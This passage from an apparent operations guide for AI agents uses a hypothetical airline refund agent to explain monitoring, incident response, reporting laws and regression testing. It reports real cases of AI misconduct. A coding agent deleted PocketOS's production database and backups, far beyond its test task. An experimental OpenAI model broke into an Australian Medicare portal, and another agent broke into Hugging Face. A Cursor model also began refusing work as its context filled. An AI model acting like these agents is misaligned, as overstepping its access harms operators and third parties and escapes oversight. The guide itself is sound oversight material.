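An average can hide a serious fault in a small part of the traffic. If a new prompt goes to 10% of customers and doubles their rate of wrong refunds from 1% to 2%, the overall rate rises only to 1.1%. The airline should therefore compare rates by version, and also by language, type of booking and payment method. But if it makes 20 comparisons at the 5% significance level, it should expect about one false alarm when nothing is wrong. It can set a stricter level for each comparison, such as 0.25%, and check any suspicious result against the next week's data.

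Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes a fault of this kind on a much larger scale. On August 5, 2025, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers meant for much longer inputs, which gave worse answers. At first this affected about 0.8% of the model's requests. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the problem worse, and in the worst hour, two days later, it affected 16% of requests. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users got bad answers repeatedly while others saw nothing wrong.

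Two more bugs arrived on August 25 and 26. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other sometimes made the software discard the most likely next token.

Anthropic's tests didn't show the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company says it relied too much on noisy evaluations. Its privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations, and the symptoms differed between platforms. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change.

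A random sample of 373 requests would probably have included at least one of the misrouted 0.8%, but the reviewer might have seen only a mediocre answer. Comparing quality across server types would have been more likely to expose the fault. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

Something similar happened with Claude Code in spring 2026. Anthropic says its three changes affected different parts of the traffic at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug in idle sessions hard for Anthropic's staff to reproduce.

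### Silent failures in one production system

Software can check only for faults that someone has thought of. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, documents 22 incidents over eight weeks in which a personal assistant failed while its automatic indicators looked normal. The assistant ran about 40 scheduled jobs and sent the results to its owner. Its 4,286 tests and 827 further checks kept passing through most of the incidents. A person reading the output as a user found about 70% of the failures. The incidents went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days.

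In one incident, error messages got into the notes that a model was summarising. The model turned them into an analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and the assistant sent the invented story to the user as a routine digest. In another, 67 of the checks had been running empty code for months and passing every time. Wu discovered this by deliberately introducing a fault that a check should have caught. The airline could likewise put a $360 refund for a $180 seat through a test copy of its system to see whether the alarm goes off.

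Wu reviewed 15 of the incidents and concluded that the existing checks could not have fully prevented any of them. Checks added afterwards would largely prevent 13 from happening again. In 12 cases, the checks had missed the problem because nobody had thought to cover that aspect of the system.

The study covers a single system with one human operator, who classified the incidents with help from an AI model and without independent reviewers. It includes only failures that the automatic indicators had missed, which inevitably makes the tests look bad, and it omits failures that nobody has noticed yet. Even so, Wu's main remedy takes little enough time to try. Someone spends 30 minutes a week using the product and looking for anything odd, without fixing it on the spot. At the airline, a manager could book two seats, cancel one and check the refund.

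### Checking before or after an action

Checking an action before it happens can prevent harm, but it delays every customer and sometimes blocks a good request. A later check can use slower methods and evidence that emerges after the action, but it helps the affected customer only if the airline can still remedy the harm.

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* (September 2025), from a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil-society groups, bases the need for real-time checks on three factors. They are the stakes of the action, how easily someone can reverse it, and the agent's affordances, meaning what its design allows it to do. An agent that chooses its own tools and remembers earlier sessions needs closer checking than one that follows a fixed workflow. For the airline, the criteria might lead to these choices:

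| Action | Stakes | Reversible? | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel seats on a nearly full flight | High | Often not | Fixed rule before the action, and a person if the rule fails |
| Pay a large refund | High | Usually | A person before the action |
| Pay a small refund | Moderate | Usually | Fixed rule before the action, and a random sample afterwards |
| Tell a traveller whether she needs a visa | High | Not once she has reached the airport | Model grader before the reply |
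| Explain the baggage allowance | Low | Yes, with a second message | Random sample afterwards |

Partnership on AI is stricter about money and lists financial transactions as irreversible. The airline can often recover an overpayment, but it can't count on the customer's cooperation. It may therefore want to run the fixed rule before every refund, however small.

Delays and false alarms limit how much the airline can check in advance. A fixed rule adds almost no delay, but a grader that takes two seconds on each of three tool calls would lengthen an eight-second refund to 14 seconds. With a 2% false-alarm rate, checking all 6,000 changes in advance would hold up about 120 good ones a week. Partnership on AI also recommends checks across steps. The airline could do this by keeping a running total of refunds for each booking.

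Some engineers would rather restrict the agent than monitor it, for example by giving it a payment tool that can't refund more than the price of the cancelled seats. Srikumar and Nguyen agree that such limits matter, but point out that these limits work only against failures someone has predicted.

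## Responding to an incident

An incident is an event that has caused harm, or has come close enough to causing it that the operator must act immediately. The airline's losses then depend largely on how fast people respond.

### What delay costs

Suppose a storm grounds flights and the agent pays 100 refunds an hour. A new prompt makes 30 of them wrong, and each wrong refund costs the airline $150. The airline loses $1,500 if it stops the agent after 20 minutes and $13,500 if it takes three hours to do so.

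Four measures show where the time went. The times below are invented.

| Measure | Starts when | Ends when | Quick response | Slow response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | The agent pays the first wrong refund | An alarm goes off or a person notices | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Time to acknowledge | The alarm goes off | A named person takes charge | 3 minutes | 163 minutes |
| Time to stop | That person takes charge | The agent can no longer pay wrong refunds | 7 minutes | 7 minutes |
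| Time to notify | The alarm goes off | The people affected hear about it | 4 hours | 2 days |

In the slow response, the alarm went unanswered for 160 minutes longer, which cost $12,000. Software that called a second person after five minutes would have saved most of that money, whereas a better alarm would not have.

Detection can also be the slow part. If the airline relied on its nightly check of payments against fare rules, and the check ran 12 hours after the fault began, the airline would already have lost $54,000 at the same rate. It usually has to search old traces to learn when a fault began, so it can record the time to detect only afterwards. Its average time to detect will also be too low, because it leaves out incidents that nobody has found yet.

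### Who decides what

Responsibility for an agent can be unclear because its work crosses departments. Aquino (2026), in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, gives the example of an agent that explains a parental-leave policy, calculates eligibility and files the request. If it makes a mistake, the personnel department, the IT department and the compliance team could each think that another should deal with it. The airline's agent likewise affects payments, bookings and customer service, so the airline should assign each step in advance. It might do so like this:

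| Step | Work | Who has authority |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm | Check recent refunds against the fare rules | Engineer on call |
| Grade severity | Judge the damage, whether the airline can undo it and whether it is growing | Engineer on call, then the incident lead |
| Stop or restrict | Pause refunds or the whole agent | Engineer on call or call-centre supervisor, without asking anyone |
| Withdraw credentials | Block the agent's access at the payment system | Owner of the payment system |
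| Preserve traces | Suspend deletion and copy the records | Incident lead |
| Undo | Recover payments and restore bookings | Finance for money, customer service for seats |
| Tell those affected | Write to passengers and, where the law requires it, to regulators | Head of customer service, with the airline's lawyers |
| Find causes | Work out what happened and why nobody saw it sooner | Engineers, with someone from outside their team |
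| Restart | Decide that the agent is safe to run | Incident lead and head of refunds together |

The incident lead coordinates the response. At three in the morning this may be the engineer on call, until someone more senior wakes up.

### From the alarm to the stop

The engineer can confirm the fault by checking the ten latest refunds. If only the usual 1% of refunds are wrong, she would find two or more wrong ones in about one of every 230 such checks. If 30% are wrong, she would find at least two 85% of the time. If she finds none or one, she should check another ten before dismissing the alarm.

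She can pause refunds before she finishes checking. A 30-minute pause would delay 50 customers. If each delay costs the airline $6 in staff time and goodwill, the pause costs $300, whereas 30 more minutes of the fault would cost $2,250. Pausing is therefore worthwhile if the probability of a real fault is above 300/2,250, or about 13%. For this reason, a supervisor should be able to pause refunds without permission, but restarting them should take two people.

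The airline can judge an incident's severity by damage and reversibility, as it does for near misses, but it also has to consider whether the harm is still growing. Ten wrong refunds with another due in two minutes are more urgent than 50 from a fault that ended yesterday.

The airline then has several ways to restrict the agent.

| Restriction | What passengers can still do | What can go wrong |
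|---|---|---|
| Full shutdown | Phone or write to staff | Staff can't cope with the extra work during a storm |
| Read-only mode | Ask questions and look up bookings | The agent can still give wrong advice |
| Return to manual approval | Everything, but more slowly | Tired reviewers approve wrong refunds |
| Return to an earlier version | Everything | The new version wasn't the cause, or the old one no longer works with current tools |

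Under manual approval, reviewers who catch 40% of errors would still let through 18 of the 30 wrong refunds each hour, at a cost of $2,700. Read-only mode is a better first response to the storm fault because it stops the payments while passengers can still check their flights. The engineer can then look at the version stamps in the traces. If the wrong refunds all came from prompt 42, going back to prompt 41 will probably fix the problem, but it won't help if someone has entered a fare rule incorrectly.

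Full shutdown is right when the engineer can't tell what the agent is doing, or when its words alone could cause harm, as with visa advice. But it can interrupt a job halfway through. If the agent has cancelled a passenger's old seat but not yet booked the new one, the passenger has no seat. The software should therefore list unfinished changes whenever anyone stops the agent, so that staff can complete them first. The stop must also cover sub-agents and scheduled jobs, which may otherwise keep running.

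A stop button sends a stop command to the agent's own software. Withdrawing the agent's credentials, the keys that let it into other systems, makes the payment system reject its requests even if part of that software is still running. The agent needs its own credentials for this, because withdrawing credentials it shares with the airline's website would stop refunds there too.

### After the agent has stopped

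Before repairs begin, the incident lead should pause the deletion of old traces and copy the prompt, guards, fare rules and payment records as they stood during the fault. Restoring an earlier prompt may overwrite the version that caused the error, and the engineers will need that version to reproduce it.

The airline can then search its traces for every refund that the fault affected. It should recover the money with a program that recalculates each amount, without using the faulty agent, and test the program on a few payments first. Some harm can't be undone. For example, if a seat on a full flight has been resold, the airline can offer the passenger only another flight and compensation.

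Passengers need to know what happened to their own booking and whether they have to do anything. The airline can send the first message before it understands the cause, if it separates what it has confirmed from what it is still checking. A passenger who has received $150 too much would rather hear that within hours than find the money gone from her account the next week.

Finding the cause means explaining both the error and the delay in catching it. In the storm example, the new prompt caused the wrong refunds, but most of the loss occurred because nobody answered the alarm. Investigators who stopped at the prompt would miss the more expensive fault.

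The airline should restart refunds only when it can reproduce the error in a test copy, the repaired version passes the same test, and the alarm goes off when someone deliberately puts the old fault back. If engineers can't reproduce the error, the agent can return in read-only mode while they keep looking.

### Letting an agent answer the alarm

Because a slow acknowledgement can do so much harm, some operators have an AI agent triage alarms by finding out whether each one is real, what has broken and whom it affects. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes how this works in the team that runs the servers for Kiro, Amazon's programming agent.

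At 2:33 one Sunday morning, an alarm reported that a model's replies were stalling partway through. A program opened a ticket and started an agent session. The agent could choose from 107 written playbooks. It could read the logs but not change the systems it was investigating. After 13 minutes and 35 seconds, it posted a diagnosis, with each claim linked to the search that supported it. The engineer on call read the diagnosis and decided what to do.

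The agent only reads data in 96.9% of its tool calls, and Somarouthu considers the rest few enough to require approval. In an investigation of 200 calls, about six would change something, such as a ticket. In one case, the agent traced 96.5% of errors to two isolated groups of servers, although the alarm had suggested a capacity shortage across the whole model. An engineer could also have found this, but probably not on a weekend night.

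This is Amazon's account of its own product, and it doesn't give the share of diagnoses that were wrong. The 13 minutes covers only the time to a diagnosis, which left open whether the cause was a software bug or a change in capacity. Mistakes can also spread, because the system stores engineers' corrections and gives them to every later session. Somarouthu acknowledges that the step that saves these lessons has failed before.

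Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, worries about agents that also make repairs. He was responding to Boris Tane, who proposes that agents answer every alarm, fix what they can and call a person only when they are stuck, and who has founded a company on the idea. Hochstein expects this to work in many cases. But he predicts that agents will one day meet a fault too complex for them, try to repair it anyway and make it worse before anyone steps in. People would then have to understand both the original fault and the agents' repairs, perhaps while the agents were still making further repairs. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) quotes an engineer, Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, who shares the concern that an agent may build further actions on its first mistake.

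Hochstein is predicting such incidents, not reporting ones that happened, and Kiro mostly avoids the danger he describes because its agent investigates and a person decides. The airline could do the same and let its triage agent take only one action, pausing refunds, because a person can easily undo that. It should not let the agent restart refunds or edit the prompt.

Even a read-only agent may mislead a tired engineer, who may approve a well-written diagnosis as readily as reviewers approve a refund. The airline can test for this by giving the agent old incidents with known causes, and by occasionally giving engineers a wrong diagnosis in a drill. The triage agent should also run separately from the agent it watches, because if both depend on the same model provider, one outage could stop both the refunds and the investigation.

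### The PocketOS deletion

On April 24, 2026, a programming agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that provides reservation and payment software to car-rental businesses. It also deleted the backups that PocketOS kept with its hosting company, Railway. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was supposed to be doing a routine task in a test environment.

The deletion took nine seconds. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, was at his computer, but he told Aquino that he began asking what had happened when he received text messages because systems were going down. He probably learned of the deletion within minutes, though nobody has published an exact time, and by then it had finished. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order, which would still have been too slow to prevent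 the PocketOS deletion.

About 30 hours later, Crane published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The AI-written incident summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) puts the outage at 30 hours. But Aquino reports that Crane was still working to restore service when he wrote his post, so full recovery probably took longer.

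A less reliable account, *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026), adds that Railway's chief executive helped restore data within an hour of joining the public discussion. It gets the date of the deletion wrong by a day, so its other details should be treated with some caution. If the hour is correct, PocketOS spent much of the incident waiting for someone who could help. The airline should have an emergency contact at every company that holds its data, and should test the number before an incident.

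According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, Railway helped recover data and improved its safeguards. Particle.news' *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* describes the improvement as a delay before deletions take effect. The delay gives people time to reverse a deletion that an agent could otherwise complete in seconds. Backups that the agent's credentials couldn't reach would also have protected PocketOS.

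Crane also asked the agent why it had deleted the database, and it replied that it had guessed instead of checking and had broken explicit rules. This reply is weak evidence of the cause, because a model writes such explanations after the event and they may be plausible but inaccurate. The better-supported findings are that the agent's access went far beyond its task and that, by Crane's account, Railway's system required no confirmation. Crane was a customer of the companies he blamed and the incident had harmed him, so an outside investigation would have been useful.

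### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an experimental OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a website with statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. During internal training and evaluation, OpenAI had given the model a research question about spending on skin medicines. Customers were not using the model, but OpenAI still had to detect the breach, stop it and tell those affected.

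Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs most of the timeline from emails and text messages that the government gave parliament. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian, adds two later steps. The table uses Australian dates, so the breach falls on June 19 instead of June 18.

| Date | What happened | Days since the breach |
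|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The model gets into the portal | 0 |
| August 12 | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible | 83 |
| September 11 | The agency's staff find the email in a daily check, after almost 36 hours | 84 |
| September 15 | The agency confirms the weakness and tells Australia's signals intelligence agency | 88 |
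| About September 19 | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator know | 92 |
| September 22 | The agency first contacts OpenAI for details | 95 |
| September 24 | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, makes the breach public | 97 |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to detect the breach, and found it only because another incident had prompted a review of old training and evaluation runs. In July one of its agents had broken into Hugging Face. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with that case who say OpenAI noticed only well after others had contained the threat. TechTarget also mentions an intrusion by one of Anthropic's models that went undetected for months.

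After documenting the breach, OpenAI waited another 29 days to notify the agency. Bot Mutiny reports that the company wanted to send a detailed account after completing its investigation, but admitted it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Even after that wait, the September 10 email reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, whereas the later statement quoted by Gibson (2026) in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. An early notice marked as incomplete would have given the agency a month to start its own checks.

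The Australian side lost time as well. The message went to an inbox that staff checked once a day, although it could have gone directly to a security team. It took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. The agency waited 12 days to ask OpenAI for details, although OpenAI had offered a briefing in its email.

The damage seems to have been small. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reports that Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor" because the data were aggregate statistics and included no individual's medical records, but called the delay in reporting utterly unacceptable.

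OpenAI apologised on September 28 in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). According to Gibson, the company has expanded its monitoring and added network restrictions and controls to block live internet access. The Australian government ordered a review. *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, from the prime minister's department (PM&C), covers the government's own escalation procedures and the duties of AI companies.

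On November 10 the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. Stanciuc (2026), in *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*, reports that the government plans a regulator with the power to impose large fines and a duty on AI companies to report serious incidents quickly. These plans aren't law yet. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the recommendations only ask officials to consider a reporting deadline and set no starting date.

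### Legal duties to report

Laws elsewhere already set deadlines, but most of the new AI laws apply to the companies that develop the largest models rather than to operators like the airline.

| Law | Whom it binds | What they must report | Deadline | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, the most computing-intensive general models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Since January 2026 |
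| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models with over $500 million in annual revenue | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | From January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Providers of high-risk systems, with related duties for organisations that use them | Serious incidents | 15 days at most, and less for the gravest cases | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation | Organisations responsible for personal data | Personal data breaches, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours | Since 2018 |

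*New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) describes both state laws. Neither covers an airline that builds its agent on someone else's model, even if it pays many wrong refunds. California's definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. It mainly covers death, injury, catastrophic risk and models that deceive their developers in ways that make catastrophe more likely, so the Medicare breach would probably not have qualified.

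The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Providers of high-risk systems must report a death within ten days and a disruption of critical infrastructure within two. They must also collect and analyse performance data for as long as their systems are in use. An organisation that uses someone else's high-risk system must monitor it and tell the provider and the authorities about any serious incident.

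*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) explains that an amendment has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. A separate duty to report serious incidents already covers providers of the most powerful general-purpose models.

Handling ordinary refunds isn't on the EU's list of high-risk uses. If the airline used an agent to choose among job applicants, that agent would be high-risk. The airline could count as its provider if it built the agent on another company's model and ran it under its own name.

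Two of the Act's reporting rules are useful to any operator. A provider may send an incomplete first report and finish it later, which removes the reason OpenAI gave for waiting. A provider must also tell the authorities before changing the system in any way that could hide the incident's causes.

The airline is much more likely to have to report under the data protection rules. If the agent emails one passenger's itinerary to another, that is a data breach, and the airline has 72 hours from when it becomes aware of the breach to tell the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to the passenger whose itinerary was sent is high, the airline must tell her as well. The 72 hours include weekends, so someone on duty then has to know how to file the report. A wrong refund by itself is not a data breach.

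## Changing the agent and checking that the change helped

Most faults that monitoring finds are not emergencies, so they wait in a list until someone changes the agent. The change may have no effect or break something else. One of the airline's near misses can illustrate the whole path from finding a fault to repairing it. While handling a cancellation, the agent took a customer's word that she had booked within 24 hours, and she happened to be telling the truth.

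### From one near miss to a cause

Suppose the airline's nightly search covers 5,000 completed changes a week and finds near misses in 400 of them, or 8%. An engineer groups the 400 by the action the agent took and the lookup it skipped. In 100 of them, the agent accepted the customer's stated booking date without looking it up. If the airline prevented all 100, the near-miss rate would fall to 6%.

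The engineer reads 20 of the 100 traces. In nearly all of them, the customer mentioned the booking time before the agent had looked anything up. The prompt explains the 24-hour rule but doesn't tell the agent where to find the booking time. This is a plausible cause of the skipped lookups, but reading traces can't confirm it, so she reruns the 20 conversations in a test copy of the system, each ten times with the customer's remark and ten times without. The agent skips the lookup in 60% of the runs with the remark and 5% of those without. Any fix therefore has to work when customers volunteer the time.

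### Choosing the smallest adequate remedy

| What to change | Remedy for the cancellations | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Tell the agent to look up the booking time first | The agent may still skip the lookup |
| Tool | Make the cancellation tool demand a code that only the fare system can issue | Every cancellation takes an extra step |
| Guard | Block cancellations that have no earlier lookup | The agent may alter its request until the guard accepts it |
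| Permission | Send all cancellations to staff | Staff time and longer waits |
| Interface | Have customers pick a booking from a list that shows when they made it | Some will type their request anyway |
| Model or training | Switch models, or train on corrected examples | It is slow and can change everything else the agent does |

The best change is usually the one that fixes the problem with the fewest other effects. Even a single new line in the prompt applies to every conversation. Anthropic added an instruction to keep Claude Code's answers short, which hurt its coding in combination with other prompt changes, and withdrew it after four days.

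The engineer first adds a line to the prompt, because that is quick to try. The agent then skips the lookup in 24 of 200 test runs (12%), down from 60%. At that rate the airline would still have about 20 of these near misses a week. She then changes the cancellation tool so that it accepts only requests with a code from the fare system, which reads the booking time before issuing one. The agent can't invent a valid code, so it can no longer cancel based only on what a customer says. The extra model call and tool call add about two seconds.

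*Continually improving our agent harness* (Heule and Katz, April 2026) describes how the company Cursor adjusts the software around the models in its programming agent. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were trained on different formats for editing files, so Cursor gives each model the format it was trained on. The models then need less reasoning and make fewer mistakes. Another model began refusing work as its context filled up, and Cursor reduced this by changing the prompt. Fixes can also become unnecessary as models improve. In late 2024, Cursor capped the number of tool calls per turn and reported coding errors to the agent after every edit, but it has since dropped most such supports.

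Training is the least common remedy. Pan and colleagues found that 70% of teams prompt off-the-shelf models instead of tuning a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Teams said that prompting needs fewer examples and is less disrupted by model upgrades.

### Turning the case into tests

The original conversation makes a poor regression test (a test that a fault has not come back) because the customer was entitled to her refund, so the old agent would pass. The engineer changes one fact for the test. The customer says she booked this morning, but the database shows a booking from March, so the agent passes only if it refuses the full refund.

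She also writes a matching test in which the customer did book that morning and must get her money, because a tool that refused everyone would pass the March test. While tuning web search in its Claude app, Anthropic learned to test both when the agent should search and when it shouldn't. Tests that cover only the first can produce an agent that searches for almost everything. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, each clear enough that two experts would independently agree on the verdict. *Pioneer Agent* (2026) also pairs its confirmed failures with cases the system already handles correctly, using 30 to 100 of these for every 100 failures.

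One passing run is weak evidence of a fix when results vary between runs. An agent that makes a mistake in 12% of runs will pass a single run 88% of the time, and the engineer needs 24 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the mistake. *CASPER* (2026) addresses the same problem by evaluating groups of similar cases, since one failure may be chance and an average over the whole suite can hide which behaviour got worse.

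Tests of the tool itself can be exact. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) records every model call and tool call in a run, then replays some from the record while running others with new code. The airline could replay the agent's original cancellation request and run the new cancellation tool live to check that the tool refuses. This test needs no model calls and takes milliseconds.

Chawla and Koul tried their method on six small incidents, including one in which an agent used an order number as the refund amount. In all six, their tests failed the faulty tool and passed the repaired one. A simpler method that replayed everything from the record failed both versions because it never ran the new code. They then introduced 192 small faults into the repaired tools. The tests caught 51, including every one that let the original unsafe action through, but 110 others were undetectable because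 each recording contains only one input. The models were simulated, and the researchers wrote the incidents, repairs and tests together, so the six successes show that the mechanism works but not how many real faults it would find. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method used at BMW and Amazon Web Services, with tests built from OpenTelemetry traces and fixed model responses.

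A person has to check the expected answer in each test. If software wrote tests from the airline's past traces and assumed the agent had acted correctly, one test would require a $360 refund for a $180 seat. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) measured this risk in ordinary software. The researchers planted 60,780 faults in 145 past code changes and had language models write the tests. Without human checking, the tests enforced 8.4% to 16.9% of the faults, more than they revealed. A programmer who later fixed one of the enforced faults would see a test fail.

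Huo and colleagues point out that there is no accepted standard for when an agent has been tested enough. Passing every test is a reason to start a release, but the airline still needs to watch what happens when real customers use the agent.

### Releasing in stages

A staged release sends a small share of traffic to the new version first. Teams interviewed by Pan and colleagues often start with their own employees, whose mistakes do less harm and who can watch more closely. InfoQ (2026) reports that after the Claude Code complaints, Anthropic promised gradual releases, broader tests for every prompt change, and soak periods, in which a version runs for a while before more people get it. The company also said more of its staff would use exactly the same builds as the public, because using different builds had helped to hide the faults.

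The airline might give the new cancellation tool to its own staff for two days, then to 5% of customers for a week, then to half. At 5%, it would see about 250 changes, which is enough to notice a fault such as the tool rejecting every cancellation made from a phone, but far too few to measure a two-point fall in near misses.

The comparison needs an A/B test, in which software randomly assigns customers to the old or new version and both run at the same time. Anyone comparing this week with last week could mistake the effect of a storm or a holiday for that of the new tool. Each customer should stay on one version, and the staff who review refunds shouldn't know which version proposed them.

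The airline should also decide beforehand what would stop the release, such as a two-point drop in completed cancellations, because the new tool could prevent every near miss only by making customers give up during the extra step.

A/B tests can also rule out a change that seemed sensible. Heule and Katz tried a more expensive model for summarising long conversations, found a negligible difference in quality and dropped the idea. One of their measures was the keep rate, the share of the agent's code that remains in the user's project after fixed periods.

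### How large the test has to be

Let *p₁* and *p₂* be the rates under the old and new versions. The number of cases needed for each version is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 comes from two customary choices. The significance level is 5%, which is the chance that the test finds a difference when the versions are equally good. The power is 80%, which is the chance that it detects the difference when the rates really are *p₁* and *p₂*.

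| Measure | Old rate | New rate | Cases per version | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides of larger refunds | 3% | 2% | About 3,800 | Over six weeks at 1,200 reviews a week |
| Near misses | 8% | 6% | About 2,550 | About a week at 5,000 changes a week |
| Wrongful changes | 0.08% | 0.06% | About 275,000 | Over two years at 5,000 changes a week |

The last row assumes, as in an earlier example, that 1% of customers misstate the facts, so 400 skipped lookups lead to about four wrongful changes a week and 300 lead to about three. All three rows assume that cases are independent. If one customer often makes several changes, the airline needs more cases.

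Inattentive reviewers are one reason the override test takes so long. If they catch 40% of bad refunds and wrongly reject 1% of good ones, a fall in overrides from 3% to 2% means the share of bad refunds has halved, from 5.1% to 2.6%. If reviewers made no mistakes, overrides would also fall from 5.1% to 2.6%, and the airline would need only about 880 refunds per version, or a week and a half, to test the change. Improving the review screen could shorten every later test.

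Near misses give the quickest indication of whether a fix worked, but the airline cares about wrongful changes, and near misses can fall while wrongful changes continue. If the airline had kept the prompt line instead of the new tool, the agent might have learned to look up the booking but still act on what the customer said. The near-miss search would have counted the lookups, so the fix would have appeared to work even though customers who booked in March still got refunds.

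Because waiting two years for enough wrongful changes isn't practical, the engineer can create the dangerous situation in the test copy. She runs the March conversation 200 times with each version. If the old version pays the refund in 120 runs and the new one in none, fewer near misses mean better protection, at least for this kind of cancellation. The airline can also check whether past versions with fewer near misses had fewer reversals over the next 30 days.

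After a week of live testing, the airline finds 204 near misses in 2,550 changes with the old tool and 153 in the same number with the new one. The difference is two percentage points (95% confidence interval about 0.6 to 3.4). Completed cancellations have held steady, so the airline gives everyone the new tool. It keeps the March conversation and its twin in the test suite.

### Airbnb and NVIDIA

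Training on user feedback also turns findings into changes, but it can alter much more of the system. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an Airbnb trial of a system that drafts replies for customer-service staff. For each case, the staff compared two drafts, recorded whether they used one and why, marked which retrieved documents were relevant, and named any that were missing. Forty people did this for more than 5,000 cases alongside their normal work. The new process cut the time needed for model updates to weeks, from three months when people labelled old conversations separately.

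| Measure | Original models | Trained on separate labels | Trained on live labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents found in the first 75 results | 63.4% | 67.0% | 70.8% |
| Share of the top eight documents that were relevant | 35.7% | 39.4% | 41.0% |
| Helpfulness score (0 to 1) | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |

Staff also adopted the drafts 4.5% more often. But training on the separately collected labels had already produced roughly half to 70% of the improvement in each row, so live labelling accounts for the rest and for the shorter cycle. The trial was brief and covered only English-speaking customers, and models did much of the helpfulness scoring.

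Airbnb's most useful result for other operators may be that training a model only on which draft staff preferred made its citations worse. Zhao and colleagues found that helpfulness rose from 0.694 to 0.766, but the match between the documents the model cited and those people cited fell from 0.123 to 0.109. When they kept only examples in which staff had also used the draft, helpfulness was 0.718 and the citation score rose to 0.137. A reviewer who sends a draft to a customer becomes responsible for it, which isn't true of one who only states a preference.

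*Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA used complaints to start improving an assistant that answers questions for more than 30,000 of its employees. In three months the assistant received 495 thumbs-down ratings. The team traced 26 of them to a router that sent questions to the wrong part of the system. For example, it sent a question about vacation days to the public-holiday calendar. They estimated that about 16 more came from a step that rewords questions.

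They replaced the large model in each step with one about a tenth of the size, trained for that job.

| Step | Large model | Small trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Router | 96% correct, 0.26 seconds | 96% correct, 0.08 seconds |
| Rewording | 73.8% correct, 1.9 seconds | 77.5% correct, 1.1 seconds |

The small router was right only 14% of the time before training, and 86% with a better prompt, so training made a real difference. Training also cut the router's delay by about 70%, but that saves only 0.18 seconds on an answer that takes about 12 seconds. The gain in rewording was measured on about 500 artificial test questions based on four real failures, and it could be due to chance.

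Perfect repairs to both steps would have removed only 8.5% of the complaints, because the rest had other causes. The paper gives no complaint rate after the change. Only 32 of the 140 routing errors that the model grader flagged were real, so 77% of its flags were wrong. The paper reports 77% as the grader's success rate, which looks like a mistake. Shukla and colleagues recommend releasing such changes to a small group first, with a rollback plan ready.

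### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor updates its models far more often. It uses reinforcement learning, in which software scores each of a model's outputs and adjusts the model to raise its scores, which are called rewards.

The company first tried this with Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025), give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for a suggestion the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one she rejects and 0 for staying silent. If *p* is the chance that she accepts, the expected reward for a suggestion is

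0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so suggesting pays only when *p* is above 25%. Each round of release and data collection took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a rate 28% higher. Multiplying the two (0.79 × 1.28) gives about 1.01, so programmers accepted almost the same number of suggestions as before and had fewer bad ones to ignore.

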